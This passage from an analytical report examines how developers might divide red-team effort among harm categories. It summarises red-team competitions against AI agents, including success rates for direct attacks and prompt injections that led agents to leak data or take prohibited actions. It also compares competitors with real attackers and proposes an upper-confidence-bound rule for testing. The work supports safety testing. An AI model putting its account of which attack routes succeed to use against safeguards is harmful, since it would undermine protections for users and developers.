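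This is a true allocation problem, but the malicious users in the game want to waste computing power and slow the service down. The defender's objective counts delay and computation, not dangerous answers, so a defender who followed it would have no special reason to check a short request about a biological weapon.

Huang and colleagues argue that the problem is NP-hard by comparing it to the knapsack problem, but they don't work out the reduction in detail. They also claim that the game has equilibria both with and without randomisation. The existence of an equilibrium with randomisation follows from John Nash's theorem for finite games. Their argument for an equilibrium without randomisation requires that a mixture of two available choices is also an available choice, which isn't true of a finite list of servers or requests.

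Their experiments used three small servers, a seven-billion-parameter model and 20 simulated users, four of them malicious. Compared with no checking, their method reduced the average delay per token for honest users by about 16% and graphics processor use by about 18%. These results support selective checking as a way to save computing power, but they don't show how a developer should divide checks among kinds of harm.

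### A large red-team competition

Neither game includes data on how people choose targets. Large red-team competitions produce a lot of this data, and developers often rely on them to find weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a challenge that Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times.

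The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools, a forbidden goal and criteria for success, and released them in four weekly waves. Participants did not know which model they were attacking. They shared $171,800 in prizes for total successes, speed and being first to break a target. An automated judge gave quick decisions, and government experts could review them on appeal.

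The table gives success rates by type of violation. In a direct attack, the participant talks to the agent. An indirect attack is a prompt injection.

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
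| All four types | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Prohibited actions were the hardest to obtain by direct attack and the easiest by indirect attack, so a developer's ranking of these types by how well it protected them would depend on the attack method. The testing game uses the same p for every unprotected box, and these results suggest that even a separate p for each category would not be enough.

The rows are also much broader than harm categories. "Prohibited content", for example, includes malicious code, scams and copyrighted text. 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is a rate of 3.4%, not 12.7%. The difference may be because the organisers calculated their rates per user session, and a session can probably contain many attempts.

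Dziemian and colleagues' competition was a smaller successor with $40,000 in prizes and 464 participants. To succeed, attackers usually had to cause a harmful action and hide the attack from the user. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using specialised tools, 3.1% against those operating a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of this competition up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week bounty for attacks on agent systems that companies use.

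### How red-teamers differ from attackers

The table compares participants in these two competitions with the attacker in the testing game.

| | Competition participants | Attacker in the testing game |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Choose among scenarios the organisers wrote | Can attack any category |
| Pay | Prizes for successes, mostly regardless of harm | Gains the harm value |
| Access | See the task and the model's responses, and in Dziemian and colleagues' event the whole conversation | Gets one imperfect report per category |
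| Permission | May probe and attack openly | Probes without risk by assumption |
| Stopping | When the event ends or more prizes seem unlikely | After m attempts |
| Reporting | Submit successful attacks to the organisers | Has no reason to report anything |

Hired red-teamers also differ from attackers because the developer usually assigns them a subject. The firms that tested Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards could not switch to fraud halfway through if it looked easier. Their results show how well the safeguards in one category withstand sustained effort, but not whether attackers would choose that category.

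Prizes affect which targets competitors attack. A prize for the total number of successes rewards repeating whatever works on the weakest model, while a prize for the first success encourages people to attack targets that nobody has broken. Neither prize depends on how much harm an attack would do, so a participant could earn as much from tricking an agent into marking an email as read as from getting it to insert a backdoor into a program.

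Competitors' access made their task easier than that of a real attacker, who, as Dziemian and colleagues point out, would need to find out which tools an agent has and what it is working on. They therefore treat their rates of 0.5% to 8.5% as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. That claim is too strong, because the rates are averages over all participants, and a few skilled ones produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with a working method would succeed far more often. Most successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again when the researchers reran them.

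Real attackers risk being banned, unlike red teamers who have permission to attack. They may therefore make fewer obvious attempts than red teamers in a competition, but they don't have to stop after three weeks. Anthropic's misuse reports describe people who worked on one goal for weeks and returned after a ban.

For patches, the most important difference between red teams and attackers is that organisers pass a red-teamer's discovery to the developer, while a criminal keeps it secret. Public claims of a jailbreak fall in between and can be hard to assess. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release, Anthropic responded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Competitions avoid much of this kind of dispute by recording every exchange,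 agreeing on criteria beforehand and using judges who do not work for the company whose model is being tested.

### What competition results can estimate

Competition results are most useful for estimating p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for a stated model, method and kind of participant. They can also show whether one attack works in several scenarios, which helps estimate the risk of a universal jailbreak. They provide little information about harm values or how attackers divide their attempts.

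Even p is hard to interpret, because it depends on how participants divide their attempts among categories. Suppose attempts succeed 10% of the time in one category and 1% in another. The overall rate is 5.5% if participants divide their attempts equally, but 9.1% if they make nine-tenths of them in the weaker category. The overall rate can therefore rise even when the success rate in each category stays the same.

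The number of successes also doesn't show how many targets were broken. Only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios and every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, they would have broken it in about 30. Uneven effort and differences in difficulty could both explain the gap. The total number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line, without the flattening seen when an attacker keeps trying the same targets. Participants could move to new scenarios and reuse what worked, so a steady overall rate is compatible with diminishing returns on each target.

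Well-protected categories need the most testing. If no attempt succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about three divided by the number of independent attempts. Showing that the success rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 attempts without a success, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Neither competition measured the accuracy of probes (a and b), but a similar event could. Before the serious attempts begin, organisers could let each participant send a few mild questions in every category, ask them to guess which categories have special safeguards, and compare the guesses with the truth. If the participants then chose their targets freely and earned more for worse harms, the event would closely resemble the testing game.

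### Dividing red-team hours among categories

A developer with a fixed number of red-team hours has to decide which categories to test without knowing where the flaws are. This resembles the multi-armed bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each play may win money and also gives the gambler information about that machine's odds. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best against trying those he knows little about.

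One standard solution, the upper confidence bound rule, gives each option an optimistic score and picks the highest. For red-teaming, the score could be

f + √(2 ln T / t),

where f is the share of hours in a category that produced a new flaw, t is the number of hours spent there and T is the total over all categories. The second term is large for categories with little testing. The table gives an invented example.

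| Category | Hours so far | Hours with a new flaw | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 40 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Computer attacks | 40 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Biological weapons | 5 | 0 | 1.33 |

The next hour should go to biological weapons. Testers have found no flaws there, but they have looked for only five hours, which is too short to learn much. After 15 more hours without a flaw, the category's score would drop just below that of fraud, and the team would move to fraud. If a flaw in biology mattered ten times as much, the developer would multiply its score by ten. The team would then stay on biology for about 2,300 hours without finding anything, somewhat longer than the 1,700 hours red-teamers spent on Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

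The gambler's problem also describes an attacker whose every probe is an attempt. In Han and Zhu's experiment on DeepSeek-V3, an attacker who favoured lines of attack that had worked found 17.0 jailbreaks over 50 rounds, against 17.6 for one who did not. Over 200 rounds, the totals were 79.0 and 54.4. Learning where a model is weak takes time to improve results, for a red team as much as for an attacker.

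Testing for flaws differs from playing slot machines in several ways. A slot machine can pay again for the same play, but a second report of the same flaw is worth nothing. A patch changes the odds of finding flaws, so old results become misleading. Finding one flaw may also reveal others in different categories. Testers can't all switch subjects, since an expert in computer security may know little about biological viruses.

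The gambler also wants to win as much as possible, whereas the developer wants to prevent harm. An hour spent finding an easily patched flaw in a grave category may be worth more than several hours spent finding flaws nobody can fix. Finding nothing in an hour can also be valuable if it shows that a safeguard works.

Following the scores too closely would also bias the estimates of p. If a team is unlucky in its first hours in a category, it leaves early, and nobody corrects the low rate it recorded. A developer can limit this by assigning some hours to categories at random and calculating success rates from those hours alone.
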